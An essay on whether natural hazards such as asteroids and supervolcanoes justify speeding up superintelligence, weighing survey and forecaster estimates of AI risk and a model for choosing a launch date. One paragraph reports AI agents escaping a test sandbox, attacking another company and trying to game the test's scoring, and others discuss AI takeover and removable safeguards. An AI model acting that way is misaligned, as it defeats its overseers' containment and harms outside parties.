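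People would probably have time to build a defence against an asteroid, because one found by a survey is likely to be decades or centuries away from any impact. Comets from the outer solar system are much harder to defend against, because they arrive fast and with only a few months' warning. In 1994 Sagan and Ostro thought that comets might make up as much as a quarter of the serious impact hazard, and that a defence against them was probably beyond what civilisation could afford. Superintelligence might provide such a defence long before other means could. But impacts large enough to threaten the species are very rare, and comets would cause only a minority of them.

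Ord's estimate of the risk from all asteroids and comets, about 1 in 100 million per year, already takes the surveys into account. Even if AI removed all of that risk and nothing else would, having AI ten years sooner would avert a risk of about 1 in 10 million.

### Living through a volcanic winter

Supervolcanoes account for nearly all the natural risk in Ord's estimates, so premise 2 depends mostly on them. Nobody can stop an eruption. Engineers might one day cool a magma chamber by pumping water through it, but no one has tried this on the necessary scale, and superintelligence might make it practical.

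Until then, the protection available is against hunger. A very large eruption, like a large impact, would dim the sunlight for several years and ruin harvests, and the world's grain stocks would last only months. In their book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce proposed growing mushrooms on dead wood, feeding bacteria on natural gas and extracting sugar from leaves. They argued that such methods could feed everyone through years without normal harvests. Other researchers have studied farming seaweed and moving cold-tolerant crops closer to the equator. None of these methods has been tried at close to the required scale, and most would need factories and trade to keep working.

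Preventing extinction is much easier than feeding everyone, though. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everybody in every kind of environment where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. He cites a study of nuclear war between Russia and the United States, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight in much the same way. It estimated that more than 5 billion people could die, which would leave up to 3 billion alive. Even a famine that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million.

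Survivors could live outside bunkers. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study islands as refuges, have found that Australia and New Zealand could probably still grow enough food for their populations in a severe nuclear winter. Purpose-built shelters with several years of food would be a further safeguard. They would suit this kind of disaster because most deaths would come from hunger over months or years, so people could move in after the eruption.

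The value of m is hard to infer from this evidence, so the one-half in the example above is a guess. Only new measures, such as factories that can switch quickly to making food, belong in m. If islands and existing food supplies already make extinction unlikely, a good estimate of δ will reflect that, and subtracting them again would count them twice. The true value of m could be much lower than one-half if governments do nothing, in which case more of the reduction in risk would be due to AI.

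### Settlements beyond Earth

A settlement on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth only once it could survive without supplies from Earth. It would need to make its own air, food, medicines and machine parts, and to replace the machines that make them. Until then, whatever destroyed civilisation on Earth would probably doom the settlement too. Superintelligence might shorten the wait, but humanity would still be exposed until the settlement became independent.

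Shelters on Earth would provide much of the same protection as a space settlement, more cheaply. Even after an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would have breathable air and liquid water, which Mars lacks. A settlement would be more useful against something that made the whole Earth uninhabitable. The brightening Sun will eventually do that, but so far in the future that delaying space settlement by a few decades makes no difference.

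Settling space could also create new dangers. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that bombardment with asteroids becomes more plausible once people live on several worlds. A Martian colony would be closer to the main asteroid belt than Earth is, and an attack on Earth would do no damage to Mars. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* acknowledges that settlement could raise this risk, but questions whether Mars would treat the whole Earth as an enemy. Political divisions on Earth might continue, for example, and an attacker might want to capture the planet's resources instead of destroying them.

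### When the defence is also a weapon

Sagan and Ostro thought that asteroids could become weapons well before anybody settled Mars. People who can deflect an asteroid headed for Earth can also put a harmless one on a collision course. They thought this would be harder, but not many times harder. Large impacts are so rare that even a small yearly chance of misuse could exceed the natural risk. They imagined misuse by a dictator or by a religious fanatic hoping to bring about the Day of Judgment, or a mistake by technicians.

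Better surveys would make it easier to find asteroids that somebody could deflect into the Earth. In 1994, when about 100 large asteroids were known, Sagan and Ostro estimated that only one per century would pass close enough for this. At the same rate, one of the 874 known today would pass that close about every eleven years.

They recommended surveying the sky now and waiting to develop deflection technology until astronomers find an asteroid on course to hit. "We lose almost nothing in terms of the safety of humanity" by waiting, they wrote, because the warning would probably come decades ahead and later technology would be cheaper and safer. The same reasoning answers the argument for speeding up AI, since it applies to any dangerous technology meant to stop asteroids. It is weaker for comets and for the few large asteroids that surveys have missed.

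Suppose a deflection system would prevent every natural impact by an asteroid of at least 1 kilometre, but somebody could also use it to cause one. Natural impacts of that size happen once every 500,000 years in the long run, so at that rate the system would make people safer as long as the yearly chance of misuse was below 1 in 500,000. But surveys have lowered the estimated risk for this century to about 1 in 12 million per year, so the chance of misuse would now have to be below that.

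Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gives several reasons to think misuse of asteroid deflection is very unlikely. Steering an asteroid into the Earth takes more precision than deflecting one, because a defender can push it almost anywhere else. Asteroids are also poor weapons because they would take months or longer to arrive, other countries could see them coming, and a large one would devastate the attacker's own country. Someone who wanted to kill everyone would probably find a biological weapon cheaper. In *The Precipice*, Ord considered a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely, but said it might still be a bigger risk than a natural one.

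The difficulty of aiming an asteroid at the Earth is a good reason not to fear accidents, since a random error would probably make it miss. It is less reassuring about deliberate misuse, because an attacker could keep correcting the course. Founders Pledge replies that defenders could push the asteroid away again, but they would need to have a deflection system ready, and Sagan and Ostro advised against building one early.

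The comparison with biological weapons depends partly on cost. Moving a large asteroid is now so expensive that anyone able to do it could more easily build other weapons of mass destruction. Superintelligence might make it cheap. Founders Pledge expects that a civilisation that advanced would also have better weapons, such as directed-energy and advanced biological weapons, and little use for asteroids as weapons. That may be right, but those weapons would also be dangerous, and the technology that removed the natural risk would have helped create them.

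## How large the risk from AI is, and whether delay lowers it

The case against haste depends on the claims that the launch risk, p, is substantial and that waiting lowers it. The launch risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe if people launch superintelligence at a given time. The rate of safety progress, λ, is the proportion by which p falls per year of waiting. For example, if p is 10% now and would be 9.8% after a year's delay, λ is 2% per year. Nobody has measured either quantity. Researchers and forecasters have offered many estimates of p, but the evidence on λ is thin and consists mostly of arguments.

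### What researchers and forecasters expect

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the method. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those invited by mistake. In one question, it asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the definition of existential risk.

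The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more.

In the 2023 round, the median was 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on that round, which had 2,778 respondents. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered this version of the question, and that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but a small shift in opinion could have caused this, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

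Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that the surveys' questions about extinction encourage people to see AI as an existential threat. Researchers who worry about AI may also be more likely to respond. AI Impacts checked the 2023 round for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that misunderstandings have made the method look weaker than it is. The sample may also be skewed in the other direction, because researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to and are probably underrepresented. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. That result is compatible with the surveys, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more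 about disinformation.

These answers are not quite estimates of p, because p is the risk if somebody launches superintelligence, while the survey question leaves open whether anyone will. A researcher who answers 10%, and thinks there is only a 50% chance that superintelligence ever exists, could put p as high as 20%. Some researchers may also have given low answers because they expect governments to step in, as a reader commenting on Hanania's essay pointed out. But the question also covers catastrophes from weaker AI and from people who misuse AI, which would make p lower than the answers suggest.

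The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is especially useful here because the same people answered questions about AI and about nature. They were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, as 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. For extinction from AI alone, the medians were 0.38% and 3%, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*.

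*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters, the group less worried about AI, rated extinction from AI by 2100 about ten times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons and about a hundred times as likely as extinction from natural causes. Their estimate of the natural risk was roughly 0.004%, or about 1 in 2 million per year, which is half of Toby Ord's figure. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* notes that the natural category excludes diseases. The gap between AI and natural causes was smaller for disasters that kill more than 10% of people within five years, where the superforecasters' medians were 2.13% for AI and 0.05% for natural causes.

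The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. This is a reason to trust their AI figures less, though they could still be right about the dangers.

The institute behind the tournament now runs a standing panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June 2026. The panel considered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median chances that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people were:

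| By the year | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A disaster on that scale could leave more than 7 billion people alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that collapse does not imply extinction, and that an AI process able to wreck the world's institutions would need some further way to kill every survivor. The same reasoning made extinction by eruption look unlikely, but it is less reassuring about AI, because an eruption ends, while a hostile superintelligence could keep looking for survivors. It could also take control permanently while killing few people, which would be an existential catastrophe that the panel's question doesn't count. The panel's figures therefore can't be used as estimates of p, though they show that informed people consider mass death from AI a real possibility.

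Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI systems put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10%. He doubts that this is independent evidence, since the models have probably learned from the published surveys. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

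Individual researchers often give much higher figures. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. In Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?*, safety specialists' estimates range from 15% over several decades to 99.9% over a century. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, who sees perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI will prevent ordinary life within a year. His figure includes wars and other collateral damage as well as death.

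People who work on AI safety are more likely than others to think AI is dangerous, so these figures are weak evidence of opinion in the field as a whole. A wider group can be just as divided. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a newspaper's questionnaire to 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at between 60% and 80%, while others called the risk low and some thought too little was known to judge.

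### Why some people put the risk near zero

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks forecasts of doom rest on a mistaken idea of intelligence. In a passage quoted in Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he argues that people imagine intelligence as a single quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He says any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that if the trend continues, some later system will be more intelligent than people.

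Pinker's point about experiments is a good reason to doubt that a new system could work out everything overnight. But to be dangerous, a system would only have to be better than people at the things that decide who is in control, such as persuasion, planning and designing weapons.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming something like a separate species. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects superintelligence soon. It disputes several claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", and that people can keep AI safe by controlling it even if its goals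 are not aligned with theirs.

The argument for speeding up AI to prevent natural catastrophes depends on AI being powerful enough to protect humanity from nature and almost certain not to harm it. Of the sceptics' claims, only the one about control supports that argument. The claim that superintelligence is impossible doesn't, because it also rules out using superintelligence to stop comets or cool magma chambers.

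In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) got out of an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. Other developers then disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. These incidents are real evidence against the idea that AI is easy to control, but weak evidence about extinction. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test scored them so they could cheat. A sceptic can fairly say that other industries have had worse accidents and learned from them.

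Other critics have questioned the urgency more than the danger. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) thought that most of the experts who signed a public warning about extinction believed runaway AI was some way off and would require a major scientific advance. If so, they argued, the harm AI was already causing should come first. It is now less safe to assume that runaway AI is some way off because, according to Wennerberg, the AI Futures Project predicted in November 2026 that an AI able to match the staff of an AI laboratory would arrive in 2027. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, still thinks such warnings exaggerate what AI will do soon. But Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him calling one insider's account of the laboratories "disconcerting (and plausible)".

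### Frequencies and judgements

Estimates of natural risk start from things people can count, such as craters, layers of ash, asteroids seen through telescopes and years of human survival. They also require some judgement, for instance about how many people would live through a volcanic winter, but the survival record limits how far wrong that judgement can be. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses that record to argue that if humans die out within a century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause, because nature has changed little in 10,000 years.

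There is no such record for superintelligence, because nobody has launched one. People can still break the danger into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply, as Andrew Ng did to reach his figure of less than 1 in 10 million. The result depends heavily on how the steps are related. Ng's last two steps are that other systems fail to stop a rogue one and that it gets the means to kill everyone, and he put each at less than 1 in 100. But if the other systems had similar training and shared its fault, the chance that they fail might be 1 in 2. If a system able to outwit them also had a 1 in 2 chance of finding the means, and Ng's first step stayed at 1 in 1,000, the total would be 1 in 4,000, which is 2,500 times higher. We can't yet tell from observation which estimate is closer to the truth.

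Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on such numbers at all. They ask readers to imagine the two of them announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would act on that without evidence, and they think a probability of extinction from AI shouldn't carry more weight just because it is a number. They add that a democratic state must justify restrictions to its citizens, and shouldn't base them on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has called 10% "not unreasonable", but Harford quotes him as adding that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

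Forecasters in this field also have a hard time learning from their mistakes. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a thousand days can check whether it rained on about a hundred of them, but nobody will be able to score forecasts of human extinction that way. Smaller disasters could help, and the project that Harford describes covers observable losses of money and life in the hope of learning something about larger ones.

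The best reply is that people have to decide how fast to build AI whether or not they have good numbers. Continuing at full speed because the risk is unknown has the same effect as assuming it is low. AI also differs from the aliens in Narayanan and Kapoor's example because several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and their present systems have already escaped from tests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues for taking the warnings seriously because so many leading experts, a good number of them independent of industry, signed a statement about extinction. Such agreement is some evidence, though much weaker than a measured frequency.

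Legitimacy is also a concern both for delaying superintelligence and for launching it. Launching it would expose everyone to its risks, including people who reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. *Politico* reports a September 2026 poll of 2,100 American adults in which 48% wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and 31% wanted it to continue.

Uncertainty about p is a particular problem for the argument from asteroids, because that argument works only if p is very small or waiting is nearly useless. Someone who is 90% confident in Ng's estimate and gives the remaining 10% to the researchers' median of 10% would put the overall risk at about 1%, nearly all of it from the possibility that Ng is wrong. They would have to be 99.9% confident in Ng's estimate to get the overall figure down to 0.01%. That much confidence would be hard to justify if these estimates are as unreliable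 as Narayanan and Kapoor say.

### How small the risk would have to be

If the natural hazard is one in a million per year, a century of natural risk equals a p of about 0.01%. The table repeats this comparison for higher hazards, using the researchers' median of 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38% as rough stand-ins for p.

| Natural hazard per year | Natural risk over a century | 10% compared with it | 0.38% compared with it |
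|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 times as large | 38 times as large |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.011% | 870 times as large | 33 times as large |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% | 87 times as large | 3.3 times as large |
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | 14 times as large | about half as large |

Natural risk is larger than AI risk only in the bottom right corner of the table, which combines the lowest panel estimate for AI with a natural hazard that the survival record almost rules out. For people who share Ng's view, natural risk is larger in every row, because his figure for AI is below a century of natural risk throughout.

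A large p is a reason to wait only if waiting lowers it, so the argument also depends on λ.

### Whether waiting makes AI safer

With extra time, researchers could learn how to align AI, developers could test their systems for longer, and governments could pass laws. Both the optimists and the pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. The panel's median expert gives a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034.

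The panel's two scenarios come closest to a numerical estimate of how much slower progress lowers the risk. In them, the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 is 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. If slow progress delays superintelligence by 20 years and the whole difference comes from better preparation, the risk falls fivefold over 20 years, so λ is about 8% per year.

That is probably too high. In the slow scenario people live with very powerful AI for fewer years before 2100, and may not have built it by then, so part of the danger is only postponed past 2100. If postponement made up three quarters of the difference, better preparation would have lowered the risk only from 10% to 8%, and λ would be about 1.1% per year. The panel didn't say how long the delay would be or how much of the difference was postponement, so λ could easily lie outside this range.

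Some developers now say they want more time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on 12 September 2026 for the industry to slow down, and SMARTmania reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Singal reports that OpenAI decided later that month not to release its newest model because of safety concerns. Shortly before, Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, had warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

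Companies lose money when they hold back a product, which makes their worries more believable. But they might also gain from rules that keep out competitors, a suspicion Lazar and colleagues raised about the industry's leaders in 2023. Holding back a product shows that a company expects to use the extra time, but not how much safer the product will be afterwards.

AI researchers disagree about the best pace. In the December 2024 survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, 29% preferred the current speed and 34% wanted it slower. These answers reflect hopes for the benefits of AI as well as views about safety. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and almost 40% wanted the most advanced work to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Sandle (2026), in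 *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping in what seems to be the same poll. The sample is small and the question was different from the 2024 survey's, so it isn't clear that opinion has changed.

Delay might reduce the risk less than people hope, for several reasons. One is that researchers will tend to fix the easiest faults first, so the tenth year of waiting may reduce the risk much less than the first. λ would then fall over time, and a short delay could be worthwhile even if a long one was not. Nick Bostrom has since modelled safety progress in phases with different speeds.

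Safety researchers may also need to study the actual systems. Nobody at OpenAI foresaw how its agents would work together in July, and this would have been hard to discover with the models of 2020. If that is typical, people might learn less from waiting ten years to build a nearly superintelligent system than from studying one for a year before launching anything stronger. A pause that prevented smaller disasters would also postpone the protective laws that some members of the panel expected those disasters to prompt before a very large one occurred.

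In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) raises a more basic doubt about alignment research. He argues that much of it makes AI more capable and so brings dangerous abilities sooner. He adds that safeguards are easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus. Nielsen thinks the main danger is that superintelligence would help people discover cheap ways to kill on a vast scale, and a well-behaved model at one company doesn't prevent that. If he is right, years of alignment research could leave p almost unchanged. Delay could still help if people used the time to control the equipment for making viruses, for example, and Nielsen himself worries that AI will improve too quickly for institutions to keep up.

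A pause could make AI more dangerous if computing power kept accumulating. Suppose developers stop training larger models for five years while factories go on making better chips. When the pause ends, developers could use all of those chips at once, and AI might improve as much in months as it otherwise would have in years. People would have little chance to learn from the systems in between. The danger would be smaller if the pause covered chips too, if companies bought fewer chips because they couldn't use them, or if developers agreed to resume gradually.

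The effect of a delay also depends on who slows down. For example, a careful developer's launch might carry a 10% risk and a careless rival's a 20% risk. If the careful developer has a 70% chance of finishing first, the overall risk is 13%. If it then waits a year, its own risk falls to 9.8%, but its chance of finishing first falls to 65%. The overall risk rises to about 13.4%, so λ for the world is negative even though the developer that waited has become safer. If both had waited and improved at the same rate, the overall risk would have fallen to about 12.7%.

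An agreement among developers would avoid this problem, but Kommersant notes that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to slow down together, it might look like collusion and break American antitrust law. Irving thinks the companies overstate the need to coordinate, and that each of them could simply stop. He may be right about a company whose rivals are far behind or just as careful, but if a careless rival is close behind, stopping alone could raise the risk. In that case, a government that wanted delay to improve safety would have to slow both companies.

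## Comparing a year of delay with a year of natural risk

According to premise 3, earlier AI shortens humanity's exposure to natural risk, and according to premise 4, this avoids more risk than haste adds. One way to test the two premises together is to compare the natural risk humanity takes on by waiting one more year for superintelligence with the AI risk it avoids. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates that a year's delay lowers AI risk by about 1 percentage point and raises natural risk by 0.0001 of a percentage point, which is Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century divided evenly over a hundred years. On these figures, waiting a year removes about 10,000 times as much risk as it adds.

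### Where the 1% comes from

The natural figure is at least consistent with 200,000 years of human survival. The AI figure is a guess built on two other guesses.

The essay first estimates the risk of catastrophe if someone had launched superintelligence in 2022. With no safety research, it suggests, the risk might have been 90% or more. Ord's estimate for the whole century is 10%, but he assumes a serious effort to make AI safe. Researchers had made only a small part of that effort by 2022, so the essay picks a figure in between, 50%, and calls it very uncertain. It then assumes that solving alignment would take about 50 years. If the risk fell steadily from 50% to almost nothing over that time, it would drop by about 1 percentage point a year.

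The essay describes a second way to get the figure, which is to estimate one year's progress directly and extrapolate. It gives no data for that estimate either, so the two methods amount to the same guess.

The steady pace is doubtful too. Researchers will probably solve the easier problems first, which would slow progress down. But more people may join the field, and their work should become more relevant as the real systems get closer. The essay's guess is that these effects roughly cancel. If so, cutting the risk from 2% to 1%, which halves it, would take no longer than cutting it from 50% to 49%, which removes only a fiftieth of it. The rate of safety progress, λ, would have to rise from 2% a year at the start to 50% a year near the end. If λ stayed at 2%, the risk after 50 years would still be about 18%.

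The essay's defence is that risks differ so much in size that an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough. This is true for natural risk, where even much larger errors would not change the conclusion. If a year's delay lowered the AI risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point, waiting would still remove ten times as much risk as it added. If the 1-point estimate is right but natural risk is at its highest upper bound, 1 in 14,000 per year, waiting would still remove 140 times as much risk as it added.

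But the defence only covers mistakes about how large the safety benefit of delay is. Delay might also do nothing for safety, or make AI more dangerous, and then it would increase the overall risk however rare asteroid impacts are.

### Choosing when to launch

Comparing single years can show whether to wait this year, but not how long to keep waiting. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who has worked on existential risk at Oxford, proposed a simple model of the whole decision in 2021. Bostrom (2026) credits him with it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and then builds more elaborate models.

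Binder assumes that the hazard rate δ stays constant until humanity launches superintelligence at time t, with launch risk p(t), and that humanity is permanently safe if the launch succeeds. The only aim is to maximize the chance of lasting survival.

To survive for good, humanity has to get through two dangers. It must last until the launch, which has probability e^(−δt), and then the launch must go well, which has probability 1 − p(t). The chance of doing both is

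S(t) = e^(−δt) × (1 − p(t))

Each year of waiting reduces the first factor but increases the second, as long as people use the time to make AI safer.

Compare launching today with launching in a year. Launching today gives a chance of 1 − p. Suppose that after a year of work the launch risk has fallen by an amount f. The chance is then (1 − δ) × (1 − p + f), because humanity first has to survive the year. Multiplying this out, and ignoring a term too small to matter, waiting is better when

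f > δ(1 − p)

The factor 1 − p is there because a natural catastrophe during the wait matters only if humanity would otherwise have survived the launch. If the launch risk is 10%, the launch would have ended humanity's future anyway in one case out of ten. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* leaves this factor out. It says that people should speed up AI if each year without it adds more than about 1% of other risk. With the paper's own starting risk of 50%, that other risk would have to be above 2% a year.

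To find the best moment, we need to know how p changes. The simplest assumption is that it shrinks by the same proportion each year, so that p(t) = p₀e^(−λt), where p₀ is the launch risk today. The yearly fall is then λp. It gets smaller as time passes, because safety research keeps taking the same fraction off a smaller risk. The cost of waiting, δ(1 − p), hardly changes. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two are equal:

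λp = δ(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the launch risk at the best moment:

p* = δ/(δ + λ)

People should wait until the risk falls to p*, which takes ln(p₀/p*)/λ years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the risk is already below p*, they should launch straight away.

In Binder's example, the hazard is 0.1% per year and the launch risk falls by 10% per year, so p* = 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. A launch risk of 10% today would take 23 years to fall to that level. But humanity's long survival shows that 0.1% per year is far too high for natural hazards alone. Only human-made dangers could plausibly be that large, and the formula treats them the same way as natural ones.

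Bostrom summarises Binder's rule as launching when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. That is the rate at which the chance of a good launch, 1 − p, is growing, not λ. In this model λ stays at 10% forever, so someone who waited for it to fall to δ would never launch.

Binder's model treats people as protected from the moment of a good launch, but there would be a gap while AI built shelters, asteroid defences or settlements in space. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, which would help to keep the gap short. A gap of any fixed length wouldn't change the best launch date. If protection always takes 30 years to build, humanity faces 30 more years of natural risk whenever it launches AI, so S(t) is lower by the same proportion for every t.

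### How long the model says to wait

The results in the table come from putting the natural hazard rates given earlier into the formula, with a launch risk that starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year. Neither Binder nor Bostrom gives these results.

| Natural hazard per year | Launch risk at the best moment (p*) | Best wait | Total risk, nature and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 92 years | 0.01% |
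| 1 in 870,000 | 0.0011% | 91 years | 0.012% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.011% | 68 years | 0.09% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.07% | 49 years | 0.4% |

The total risk from launching today would be 10% in every row. Even with the highest natural hazard, waiting 49 years reduces the total risk to 0.4%, most of which comes from natural catastrophes during the wait.

The best launch date changes little unless the natural hazard is much larger. The hazard in the bottom row is 71 times the one in the top row, but it brings the launch forward by only 43 years. Doubling the hazard roughly doubles p*, and a risk that falls by 10% a year takes about seven years to halve, so each doubling of the hazard shortens the wait by about seven years.

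The starting risk matters just as little. If it were 50%, as the essay guessed for 2022, people would need to wait 16 years longer. With the superforecasters' 0.38% as a stand-in for the launch risk, the best wait would be 59 years at an annual natural hazard of one in a million and 17 years at 1 in 14,000. At 1 in 14,000, a century of natural risk is larger than the whole risk from AI. Waiting is still worthwhile because the decision depends on how fast each risk changes during the wait. In the first year, the AI risk falls by about 0.04 percentage points, while the cumulative natural risk rises by about 0.007.

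The 92 years is not a recommendation, because the model gives no weight to people who would die of old age in the meantime. It also assumes that safety research will keep cutting the risk by 10% a year for 92 years, until it is 10,000 times smaller than it is now. Nobody knows whether that is possible, and it is hard to imagine a test that could confirm a launch risk of 1 in 100,000.

Slower progress lengthens the wait, up to a point. If λ were 1%, near the low end of the range suggested by the Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios, the wait would be about 690 years at a natural hazard of one in a million, and 265 years at 1 in 14,000. With extremely slow progress the wait gets shorter again, because waiting achieves too little to justify the exposure to natural risk. Bostrom finds a similar pattern in his models, where very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch.

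With a natural hazard of one in a million a year and a starting risk of 10%, the model's optimal wait is longest when λ is only about 0.0025% a year. That wait is 38,000 years, and it reduces the total risk from 10% to 7.4%. Few people would agree to wait that long, but they can't object that an asteroid might come first, because the calculation already includes that risk.

### When natural risk favours haste

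With a launch risk of 10% and a natural hazard of one in a million, launching now is better only if a year of further work would lower the AI risk by less than 0.9 in a million, leaving it above 9.99991%. The next table gives the break-even reduction for each hazard and compares it with the reduction a year would bring at two rates of safety progress.

| Natural hazard per year | Smallest fall in AI risk that justifies a year's wait | Fall at λ = 10%, as a multiple | Fall at λ = 1%, as a multiple |
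|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 in a million | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10 in a million | 970 | 97 |
| 1 in 14,000 | 64 in a million | 160 | 16 |

Launching sooner can still be right, most obviously if the launch risk is already tiny. Andrew Ng puts the risk from rogue AI over the next century at less than 1 in 10 million. If that were the launch risk, even a year's delay that made AI perfectly safe would remove less risk than natural catastrophes would add during that year. At λ = 10% and a natural hazard of one in a million per year, launching at once is best for anyone who puts the launch risk below 1 in 100,000. At λ = 1%, the threshold is 1 in 10,000.

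Launching sooner is also right if waiting does nothing for safety. Then f is zero, and any natural hazard favours launching now, even if the launch risk is 50%. Someone who believes this can argue from asteroids without any mistake in logic, but the benefit is small. With a launch risk of 10%, launching ten years sooner would raise humanity's chance of survival by 9 in a million.

Anyone who favours speeding up AI because of natural risk would also have to be very sure that delay doesn't make AI safer. Suppose they think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that a year's delay lowers the AI risk by one percentage point, and that otherwise it does nothing. The expected reduction is then 10 in a million, which is 11 times the natural risk from a year of waiting. To favour haste, they would have to put the chance that the year helps below about 1 in 11,000.

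Delay may be as likely to raise the AI risk by a percentage point as to lower it by one. Its expected effect on AI risk would then be zero, and natural risk would make launching now the better choice. But if the chance that delay helps were 50.005% instead of 50%, waiting would be better again. People's estimates of that chance differ by far more than this, so almost any evidence about whether delay makes AI safer matters more than all the evidence about asteroids.

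Judging year by year can also mislead. A five-year testing programme might lower the launch risk from 10% to 8% only when it is finished. In each of the first four years, someone who looked just one year ahead would conclude that waiting achieves nothing and that humanity should launch now. Over the full five years, waiting would add about 4.5 in a million of natural risk and remove 20,000 in a million of AI risk.

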